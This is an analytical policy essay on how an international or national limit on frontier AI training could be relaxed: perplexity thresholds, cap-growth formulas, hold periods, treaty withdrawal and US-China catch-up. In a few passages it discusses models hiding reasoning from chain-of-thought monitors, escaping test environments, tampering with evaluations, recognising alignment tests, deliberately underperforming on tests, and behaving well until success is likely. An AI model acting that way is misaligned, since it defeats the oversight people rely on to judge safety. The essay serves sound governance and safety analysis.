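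Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as a model's loss falls, though nobody can predict which ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the loss on OpenAI's main test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and it expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. Before passing the first limit, developers would have to reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to methods that read a model's chain of thought.

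Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

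| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so the measure would also have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

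Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it determines what they may build. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Among recent Anthropic models, those with more pretraining did better on automated tests of alignment, with misalignment scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan acknowledges that larger models may be better at recognising the tests, so these results are weak evidence that a loss limit would make models less safe.

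Pachocki had already conceded several of these points. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists his four reservations: companies use different data, perplexity does not correspond to any useful task, it does not capture gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and nobody knows how low it can go. Near that floor, a small improvement in the score could accompany a large gain in capability, so equal steps in loss would become more dangerous. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also doubts that scores from different companies are comparable. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date for one.

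Perplexity still has an advantage over training compute, because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, so a cap at that level would not have affected them. If automated research produces a burst of better pretraining methods, as Pachocki thinks could happen as soon as 2027, a perplexity limit would capture the improvement even if a compute cap failed to.

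The two companies disagree less than it appears from their exchange. Pachocki wants perplexity used alongside other measurements. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, a record of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working on site, and a waiting period before internal use. A developer would then have to stop if either its pretraining or its finished model reached an agreed level, which would close the gap that let o3 through.

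Even a perfect measure of capability would only show where a developer has to stop. The evidence for continuing would come from the monitoring milestone, which neither company has defined precisely enough for an auditor to apply. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the obvious candidate, but it is already getting weaker. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought. He hopes that stronger monitoring models can still catch specific offences, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

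### Who should judge

A company usually judges its own evidence, as Anthropic does in its current delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of its postponed training run. It accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic's October securities filing mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But investors' lawyers can more easily establish whether a company told the truth about a delay than whether it used the delay well.

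Outside evaluators with access to staff and internal records are an improvement, but they depend on the company for that access. According to thezvi, the companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have not fully kept the promise, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could set the terms of access and let the government pay the evaluators, so that a company could not punish them for an unwelcome report.

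Amodei wants governments to have the power to block training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. A clear process can at least require officials to publish their reasons, declare their interests and hear appeals.

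The institutions needed to assess this evidence hardly exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a regulatory proposal by OpenAI, found that the proposal specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended. Governments that impose a limit before building these institutions may have nobody qualified to tell them when to lift it. Finke's five-year period allows time to build them, while a 60-day wait would need experienced assessors from the start.

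An international limit probably needs separate bodies for technical judgment and political consent. A panel could decide whether the evidence met an agreed standard, and governments could decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If governments also made the technical judgment, each would be tempted to reach whatever conclusion suited its position in the race. Few governments would sign an agreement that let the panel make both decisions.

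### Who has to prove the case

When evidence is this weak, the burden of proof can decide whether a limit is relaxed. On the evidence in METR's October review, the limit would stay if Anthropic had to prove that its models were safe, but would probably be relaxed if a government had to prove that they were dangerous, since METR's best guess was that the risk was low.

The Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. A fixed expiry date puts it on those who want to continue the limit, because they have to win a new agreement before the old one ends. Westover's doubts about risk assessment make a fixed date look dangerous, because assessors may find little positive evidence of risk even when the risk is high. But the Statement's approach could keep a limit in force for decades if no one learns how to prove that a very capable model is safe.

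Putting the burden of proof on developers also protects less than it appears to if they can keep applying. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve a dangerous model one time in ten, and a company may apply every six months. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval within five years is 65 percent. In practice the same reviewers would often catch the same flaw again, which lowers the figure, but the company would also learn what they look for, which raises it. Reviewers could reduce the risk by requiring new evidence with each application and keeping some of their tests secret.

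Larger relaxations should also require more evidence. For a small increase in a compute cap, developers might only have to show that current safeguards work and that the next models will probably resemble those already tested. Ending the limit altogether should require far more, and according to METR, even the evidence about existing models is inadequate.

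## How large should each step be, how long should it last, and when should it be reversed?

A compute cap can rise slowly enough to spread out the jump in capability but still fast enough to catch up with the compute that developers own. The necessary speed is simple to calculate. Choosing how long to wait between steps is harder, because a few months without an incident provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. A government that finds it has made a mistake can lower the cap again, but it can't recall every model or method that developers produced in the meantime.

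### How fast the cap has to rise

Suppose the compute available to a developer doubles every d months. A government freezes the cap at the level available on the first day, holds it there for P months, then raises it steadily until it meets available compute T months later. By that time available compute has doubled (P + T)/d times since the freeze. The cap has to make up all those doublings in T months, so it must double every

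d × T / (T + P) months

The table uses a 12-month freeze and takes d as 6 months, the figure in Gan's scenario.

| Time allowed for the release | The cap doubles every | Growth compared with the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (immediate exit) | Not applicable | Fourfold jump on the first day |
| 12 months | 3 months | 2 times as fast |
| 24 months | 4 months | 1.5 times as fast |
| 36 months | 4.5 months | 1.33 times as fast |
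| No end date | 6 months | The same, so the cap stays a year behind |

In the last row, the cap stays at a quarter of available compute forever. Gan's replay, in which a company follows its old path a year late, works the same way.

The last column equals 1 + P/T, which doesn't depend on d. A government can therefore choose T by deciding how much faster than normal it will let training runs grow. If assessors can cope with growth 25 percent above the normal rate, the release has to last four times as long as the freeze.

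The main assumption is that the cap doesn't affect compute growth. The cap will catch up early if a long freeze weakens demand for chips, or late if developers order extra chips in anticipation of the release. The formula also leaves out better algorithms. If these make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute could grow 24-fold a year under the 24-month release, compared with 12-fold if there had never been a limit.

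The value of d is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models doubles every 5.2 months, the capacity of the largest data centre every seven months, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter every nine months. Suppose a law doubles the cap every four months because its drafters expect d to be 6 months and want the release to take two years. The release would take 40 months if d turned out to be 5.2 months, and less than ten months if d were 9.

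A law could avoid this by tying the cap to measured compute. In the 24-month release, the cap starts a year behind available compute and closes the gap by half a month every month. A regulator could adopt that rule and update the cap after each count of chips. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate how many chips they own, so inspectors would have to count them.

### What a hold period can reveal

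A hold period gives assessors time to test new models and watch how they behave in use. Statistically, a hold without incidents is only weak evidence that the next step is safe.

Suppose incidents happen at a constant rate of r a month. The chance of seeing none in n months is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. So after n months without an incident, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n a month. If n is 3, that bound is about one a month, so only higher rates can be ruled out.

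Ruling out a rate of 1 percent a month, the AI Futures Project's example of a ceiling for one company, would take about 300 quiet months, or 25 years. Observing three companies at once would cut this to a little over eight years, but only if their risks were equal and independent. Companies that use similar methods probably share many flaws.

If someone initially thinks the monthly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 percent or zero, three months without a catastrophe should lower the probability they give to the 1 percent risk only from 50 percent to 49 percent.

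Precursor incidents, the smaller failures that might lead to a catastrophe, are more useful because they happen more often. If one escape from a test environment in a hundred led to catastrophe, one escape a month would mean a risk of about 1 percent a month. Three months without an escape would then rule out a monthly risk from escapes above that level. But nobody knows the true ratio, and it probably rises with capability, because a stronger model can do more damage once it is out. A model that behaves well until it has a good chance of success would produce no precursors.

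Reviewers can use the same statistics to help decide when to extend a hold. To keep the upper bound at one incident a month, the hold must last three months if they see no incidents, about 4.7 months if they see one and 6.3 if they see two. If monitors detect only half of all incidents, each period has to double. An incident as serious as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be a reason to stop the exit whatever the count.

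The hold should also start when developers begin using the first model trained under the new cap, not when the cap rises. If training and testing take four months, a six-month hold that begins when the cap rises leaves only two months to observe the model in use.

No hold of practical length can rule out a small risk of catastrophe, so the case for each step has to rest mainly on tests and on safeguards that people understand. The hold is a check for surprises that the tests missed.

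### Few large steps or many small ones

Longer holds give reviewers more evidence before each decision, but they make each step larger because available compute keeps growing during the hold. The table divides the 24-month release into equal steps, one at the end of each hold.

| Hold period | Number of steps | Each step multiplies the cap by | Incident rates that one quiet hold rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
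| 1 month | 24 | 1.19 | Above 3 a month |
| 3 months | 8 | 1.68 | Above 1 a month |
| 6 months | 4 | 2.83 | Above 0.5 a month |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | Above 0.25 a month |

With yearly holds, each step is twice as large as the fourfold jump that the staged exit was supposed to avoid. In this example, eight-month holds make each step as large as that jump. A government that wants longer holds without larger steps has to accept a longer release.

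The schedule also has to allow for some failed reviews. If each failure keeps the cap unchanged for another hold period, the cap catches up only when fewer than P/(T + P) of reviews fail, which is a third for the 24-month release and a quarter for the 36-month one. A regulator that expects to reject half of all steps needs to plan a faster schedule or admit that the limit may be permanent.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that when society learns about a technology's risks over time, the best path of adoption starts slowly and accelerates. Equal multiples already follow this pattern, since each adds more compute than the last. But for frontier AI the later steps may also be the most dangerous, which is a reason to use smaller multiples as models approach a dangerous level.

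Steps can also differ between developers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests a higher cap on research compute for companies whose safety cases win approval. Safety work would then directly increase the research compute a company could use, although assessors would face the difficulties of judging safety cases.

### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap that, unlike a fixed schedule, adjusts to what people learn along the way. In the model, a company develops a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. People learn which partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. Scaling up cannot be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

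Under what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps how far a company may take the technology by each date. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled development itself and had only its own information, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company may go slower without penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences it might have.

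The worst case can be no better than what the regulator would achieve alone, because the company may know nothing the regulator doesn't. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. The company accepts more risk than society does, so society would also have held back if it had known what made the company do so. The company's extra knowledge therefore cannot make the result worse than the regulator's own path.

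Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only rule with the full guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator would never do better by switching to another rule partway through. Time-consistency matters for an exit lasting years because companies will ask whether the government will still want to raise the cap when the time comes.

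Koh and Sanguanmoo's companion paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), describes a similar rule as a zero marginal tax up to an evolving limit. Calero would instead put a progressive tax on research compute just below the cap. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the guarantee would fail if a tax made companies worse off for going all the way to the cap. But Calero's tax is meant to give society time to adapt to harms that grow smoothly with capability, which is a different purpose, so the proposals conflict less than they seem to.

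The model supports a type of rule but gives no numbers for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them, and they think AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy. The model also has only one company, so no rival can take advantage of a slow release. Its cap can stop rising but never falls, because the technology cannot be reversed. Real governments can sometimes reverse a step, so they also need rules for tightening the cap.

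### What happens if nobody decides

At the end of each hold, the next step can go ahead unless somebody blocks it, or wait until somebody approves it. Calero raises the first option because AI moves quickly and central decision-making is slow. A government would forecast AI progress and plan in advance how the limits would tighten or loosen, and the plan would take effect unless officials intervened.

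Whether a restriction should stay or lift automatically when reviewers run out of time depends on which mistake would do more harm. If wrongly releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe one, a step is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is below 1 percent. Reviewers who have run out of time usually can't show that the chance is that low, so the restriction should stay. For a small step well below any dangerous level, a needless delay may do more harm, and automatic release makes more sense.

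Voting rules can matter as much as the default. Suppose five governments must all approve each of four steps, and each independently approves a safe step 90 percent of the time. All four steps would then go through on schedule only 12 percent of the time. If release is automatic and all five must agree to block a step, the risk is instead that a dangerous step goes ahead. Even if each government independently recognises a dangerous step 90 percent of the time, they will fail to block it 41 percent of the time. Allowing any two governments to block a step would reduce both problems.

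### When to tighten again

If the cap rises and falls at the same threshold of estimated risk, it will oscillate. Suppose the true risk stays at 0.8 percent a month, and assessors' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the cap rises whenever the estimate is below 0.8 percent and falls whenever it is above, about half of all reviews will reverse the previous decision. If the cap rises only below 0.5 percent and falls only above 1.1 percent, 13 percent of reviews will change the cap.

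The gap between the thresholds for loosening and tightening also has to allow for the risk that the step itself adds. If a step multiplies the risk by 1.5 and the cap tightens at 1 percent, loosening at 0.9 percent would raise the risk to 1.35 percent and immediately trigger the restriction again. The step should wait until the risk is below about 0.67 percent.

Some dangers may develop too fast for scheduled reviews. In Gan's scenario, an unregulated company crosses the upper half of the capability range in less than three months. Calero therefore suggests automatic circuit breakers, which would impose restrictions as soon as some measurement crossed a threshold. US stock exchanges similarly halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. To detect an explosion of automated AI research, Calero would watch several indicators together, including how much AI speeds up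 researchers' work, what share of compute companies use to run models for internal research, and how fast scores on capability tests are rising.

False alarms would be common. If each of three companies independently had a 2 percent chance per month of triggering one, the chance of at least one during a 24-month exit would be 77 percent. A breaker would be easier to tolerate if it froze new work for only a few weeks and people who had examined the evidence decided whether to impose any longer restriction.

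Companies could also try to keep the alarm from going off. The AI Futures Project warns that they might make models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on such tasks and using AI to search the company's research for signs of deception. A shorter freeze for companies that report incidents promptly would give them less reason to avoid looking for problems.

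### England's exit from lockdown

England's exit from its third Covid-19 lockdown used many of these features. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) set out four steps from 8 March, with a minimum of five weeks between them. Four of those weeks allowed the effects of a step to appear in the data and scientists to analyse them, and the fifth gave businesses and the public notice. All the dates were the earliest possible ones. Before each step, the government asked whether:

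- vaccination was going to plan;
- vaccines were preventing enough hospital admissions and deaths;
- infections were unlikely to put unsustainable pressure on hospitals;
- no new variant had fundamentally changed the risk.

The last step could come no earlier than 21 June. A week before that date, the COVID-19 Taskforce's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) judged that the first two tests were met, the third was uncertain and the fourth had failed, because the faster-spreading Delta variant made up 96 percent of recently analysed cases. Ministers postponed the step by four weeks and planned a review after two weeks that could have ended the delay early. Modelling suggested that a shorter delay would achieve much less and a longer one little more. An AI regulator could set hold periods in the same way if it could estimate what each extra month would achieve.

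During the delay, health workers gave another 7 million vaccine doses, according to the UK government's *Moving to step 4 of the roadmap* (2021). Sonabend, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*, estimated that the delay cut the peak in daily hospital admissions from 3,900 (range 1,500 to 5,700) to 1,400 (range 700 to 1,700). Cases were still rising when the government confirmed that it would take the last step on 19 July, but it judged that all four tests were met. In *Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4*, it stressed that the link between cases and serious illness had weakened.

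Under the exit policy, restrictions stayed until the tests were met, but by law they expired on set dates. The COVID-19 Taskforce therefore had to plan for new regulations and a vote in Parliament before the delay could go ahead. An AI law could likewise keep a cap until assessors approve each step, while requiring the legislature to renew the cap every year or two. The drawback is that a deadlocked legislature could end the cap by accident.

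Even with excellent data, the effect of a single step was hard to see. Daily cases peaked at 56,282 on 15 July and halved over the next two weeks, even though nearly all restrictions ended on 19 July. A reviewer who looked only at those two weeks might have concluded that lifting restrictions reduced infections. Sonabend and colleagues think extra socialising during the European football championship probably drove the earlier surge.

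Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, found that their projections of hospital admissions had generally held up, with most of the data up to September inside the predicted ranges. The greatest uncertainties were how well vaccines worked against new variants and how people would behave. In early versions of the model, behaviour followed the legal restrictions, which proved too simple. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by assuming that developers will expand their training runs exactly as fast as the cap allows. Keeling and colleagues also report that the latest data went through a chain of expert committees before it informed policy, so nearly two weeks passed before a decision took effect.

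In a June statement reproduced by the Conservative MP Rebecca Harris, the Prime Minister called the exit from lockdown "cautious but irreversible", but the government kept plans to bring restrictions back as a last resort. On 8 December it announced "Plan B" in response to the Omicron variant, with advice to work from home, compulsory face coverings in indoor venues and Covid passes for some of them. Rebecca Harris (2021) reported that the measures would expire after six weeks, with a review after three. The UK government announced that they would end on 27 January. Plan B was much milder than the lockdown, so the government tightened restrictions without returning to the old rules.

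The comparison with AI fails mainly because assessors would have much less evidence. Officials in England could follow tens of thousands of infections a day, and they knew roughly how much protection each vaccine dose gave. AI assessors would have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, with no comparable figure for how much a month of safety research reduces it. Reimposing a cap on training would also do nothing about a dangerous model already in use, whereas restrictions on social contact slow infections whenever a government reintroduces them.

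### OPEC+ and reversible increases

OPEC+, a group of oil exporters that includes Saudi Arabia and Russia, shows how several governments can raise a shared limit. In March 2025, eight of its members confirmed that they would gradually undo voluntary production cuts of 2.2 million barrels a day. The increases were to start in April with 138,000 barrels a day and continue over 18 months. The countries said from the start that they might pause or reverse the increases, depending on the market.

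They soon sped up, raising production by 411,000 barrels a day in each of May, June and July, three times the planned amount, and by about 550,000 in both August and September. That completed the 18-month plan in six months. In October they began to undo another set of cuts with smaller increases of 137,000 barrels a day, and in November they announced a pause in the increases for the first three months of 2026.

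A small standard step is useful because governments can multiply, skip or reverse it at frequent meetings without renegotiating the whole agreement. An AI treaty could define a step as a 20 percent rise in the cap and let the parties decide each quarter whether to take none, one or two, but it should probably not let them take four. OPEC+ members earn money by selling more oil and lose market share by holding back, and AI developers would put similar pressure on their governments to speed up. A maximum increase per quarter would protect the schedule from that pressure.

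Mistakes in oil production are also much easier to correct. Prices react within hours, and a country that has produced too much can produce less the next month. OPEC+ asks members that exceed their quotas to compensate with later cuts. A developer that exceeded a compute cap could likewise accept a lower cap the next year, but it would still have the model it had trained.

### What a government cannot take back

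How much a government can reverse depends on what it has allowed.

| What the government allowed | What it can still stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Runs that have not finished | Finished models and the lessons from training them |
| Use of new models for AI research | Further research with them | The algorithms they have already found |
| Customer access through a company's servers | New requests | Outputs that rivals may have used for training |
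| Publication of model weights | Very little | Copies anywhere in the world |
| Publication of methods | Very little | Knowledge that other developers can use |

Restrictions can also come too late for a model whose developer never published its weights, because others may soon reach the same level. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap persisted during an exit, a government that discovered a dangerous ability eight months after a closed model appeared could still restrict that model, but people might already have downloaded an open-weight model with the same ability. A treaty that also covered open-weight developers would give the government more time.

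The length of each hold should depend on how easily a government could undo the step. A company can cut off access to its servers within hours, so a short trial of that access risks relatively little if the model itself is secure. Permission to publish the weights of a new frontier model should come last, after the longest period of observation, because no later rule could recall the copies already downloaded.

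## What happens if a rival or a treaty partner ends the limit early?

A country can limit its own companies only until a rival threatens to overtake it. An international limit lasts only while every party prefers it to leaving or cheating. Either kind of limit could therefore end before anyone has shown that stronger AI would be safe. The faster a rival could catch up, the less warning the other side gets, and chips that accumulate during the limit let a rival catch up faster.

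### How long one country can hold back

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months but expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis starts from an average gap of about seven months between American and Chinese public releases, then adds roughly two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer.

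ChinaTalk estimates that the US would lead China by 13 to 14 months if China could not learn from American AI. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top US companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies cut that lead by about 6.5 months by training on the outputs of American models, and ChinaTalk subtracts a little more for cheaper data, stolen secrets and ideas that spread by word of mouth.

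Copying also explains why catching up would take longer than the present lead. A follower has most to copy when it is far behind. If the leader stops, the follower gains quickly at first, then slows as it runs out of things to copy. In Gan's model,

speed of the follower = its own research + copying rate × remaining gap

If the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up once the leader stops, the implied share of its progress that comes from copying is about 80 percent at the time of the stop. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly. By the same formula, a follower six months behind would close more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

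ChinaTalk's figures are consistent with this. Chinese companies would catch up about seven months after a US halt if they kept up their present pace, and after 13 to 14 months if they had to close the whole gap through their own research. The actual time would probably be in between, because they would keep what they had already copied but have less and less new work to copy.

A country that halts alone has to restart before its rival catches up. Suppose the rival needs 12 months to catch up, restarting takes one month, and the government wants to finish restarting three months before the rival catches up. It must then decide to restart by month eight, whatever its safety assessors have found. If the rival actually needs only eight months, it will catch up on the day of the decision. Basing the decision date on regular measurements of the rival's progress would be safer than fixing it in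 advance.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's scenario, using 0.86 percent of the leader's compute for capability research is enough. If the leader uses only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stays ahead, its lead may still become too short to be useful. The table shows how close the follower comes, and the risk that either country causes a catastrophe, under several policies that the leader adopts alone.

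| Leader's policy | Shortest catch-up time along the way | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if both countries have to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | None | 29% | 94% |
| Minimum shares (5% for capability, 25% for safety) | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Wait before new models may do AI research | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
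| Monthly risk ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

The wait and the risk ceiling make the leader's AI safer but raise the total risk. They slow the leader most at high capability, so the follower, whose safety research is half as productive, catches up just when its models are most dangerous. A country acting alone therefore has reason to take most of its delay early. The last column shows that the pause removes most of the risk only if the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other, which is a reason not to rely on it.

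Better security would delay the follower. Halving the rate at which it copies lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement and probably keep its lead. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that almost any sustained restraint needs international verification. Both can be right because, by Gan's figures, a halt could last about a year but not five.

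### How treaties let their members leave

Arms control treaties usually combine a term with a right to leave early.

| Treaty | Term | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until the end of 1936, and then until two years after any member gives notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, followed by a decision on extension | Three months | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
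| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with extensions of five years | Six months | It expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | The parties extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

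Under the Washington treaty, any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving notice, without stating a reason. This protects the others from being bound while a rival is free, but it also ends the limit for them even if they want to keep it. The other four treaties require a country to state that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country itself judges whether they have, so Finke rates such clauses low for accuracy and verifiability and high for sovereignty.

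North Korea's announced withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a notice period can fail. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said it had to wait only one more day. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty could prevent this shortcut by restarting the notice period whenever a country revives an old notice.

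Russia did not have to give notice when it suspended New START, because the treaty has no provision for suspension. It refused inspections but said it would respect the limits on warheads. Satellites could still count missile silos, but they would reveal little about what a data centre is running. An AI treaty could treat refusing inspections as notice of withdrawal, so that the other members' obligations would also end on a known date.

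Even without a withdrawal clause, a country may be able to leave the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a country cite an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks this could apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Finke includes a withdrawal clause because of this same possibility, and would leave it out if no outsider could build frontier AI.

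### Is four months' notice short enough?

Finke bases the notice period on one scenario, in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The notice period should be short enough for members to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, falling at the 28th percentile.

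The calculation assumes that the members detect the construction immediately. If they notice it after a month and give notice that day, they are free of the limit in month five, while the outsider can start training in month four. Suppose training takes three months for both. The outsider then matches the members' existing models in month seven, and the members have a stronger one in month eight. A month of rough parity seems tolerable, but a country that already had a suitable building could start training at once, about five months before the members could start their next run.

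Four months looks much too long if the threat comes from a member that cheats. Gan's condition for staying ahead is

time to detect the breach + time to restart < catch-up time

If the leader has to wait out the notice period, four months of the catch-up time will pass before it can restart.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Time left to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 8 months |
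| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.7 months |
| About 33 | 4 months | None |

Finke's treaty lasts five years, so for more than two of those years a follower that cheated could catch up before the leader was legally free to respond, even if inspectors caught the cheating on the first day. A delay in restarting also makes the agreement less attractive from the start. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months only if the leader can restart at once. It would last 14.8 months with a one-month delay, 10.9 with a two-month delay, and about four with a four-month delay.

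A treaty therefore needs both a slow exit and a fast one. Four months' notice may suit a country that leaves openly, since inspectors can stay until the last day. After a proven breach, the other members should be able to suspend their own limits immediately. International law already lets a party to a two-country treaty suspend it after a serious breach, but an AI treaty would have to specify who decides whether one has occurred.

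### How likely is a breakdown?

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures Project's own analysis of Plan A gives the deal a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6.3 percent a year, or 28 percent over the five years of Finke's treaty. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) could last for decades, and at the same rate it would have a 73 percent chance of breaking down within 20 years.

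History offers a rough check, and it is more favorable to treaties. Japan gave notice after the naval treaty had been in force for 11 years, Russia suspended New START after 12, and the United States left the ABM Treaty after nearly 30. But these are all treaties that governments managed to conclude and ratify, and they covered weapons whose importance changed slowly. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in less than three years.

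Friedman thinks the main difficulty is the bargain itself. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, terms that would lead Beijing to sign but Washington to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping its promises, but they cannot give it a reason to keep them after an election or a shift in power.

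A treaty partner could also end the deal in secret. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that the rule of law would hold American companies to the terms. Nobody can verify that intention, but the difference in domestic enforcement is a reason for strict inspection. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

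Even the remaining 1.5 percent may matter. Gan's follower catches up in a year, though its own research goes only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. It gets the rest by copying. A hidden project could copy too, especially under a treaty that required everyone to publish their research. Its main handicap would be slower growth. Gan's follower doubles its compute every six months, whereas a hidden project could not easily obtain new chips if inspectors watched the factories.

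### Keeping a known distance from danger

The proposal modelled on the Iran deal would keep every country two to three years away from a dangerous system. This breakout time is long because estimates of it are uncertain. If a three-year estimate were three times too long, governments would still have a year to react. Governments could keep the same breakout time by permitting stronger models and fewer chips, or weaker models and more chips.

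The breakout time shrinks as algorithms improve. To keep it constant, governments would have to keep lowering the permitted capability or the number of chips. A staged exit raises those limits instead, so each step shortens the breakout time further. If it falls from two years to one, inspectors and governments have half as long to detect a breakout and respond.

The proposal recommends destroying the most capable existing models, but Barnett objects that no country could prove it had deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training can run on a few. A state that secretly kept a copy would start from the deleted model's level, so its real breakout time could be much shorter than the official one. Barnett also warns that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Both problems are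 easier to handle if the limit begins before developers have trained the dangerous models.

### Reserves and mutually assured compute destruction

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* lets compute grow and relies on destroying it if the deal fails. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and under it neither side could expect to benefit from its accumulated chips.

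The United States and China would each keep a protected reserve of compute so that both could return to roughly their old positions if the deal ended. According to Forethought, the reserves would preserve the shares of compute from before the deal, with 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. By 2040, the shares in use would be 35, 20 and 45 percent.

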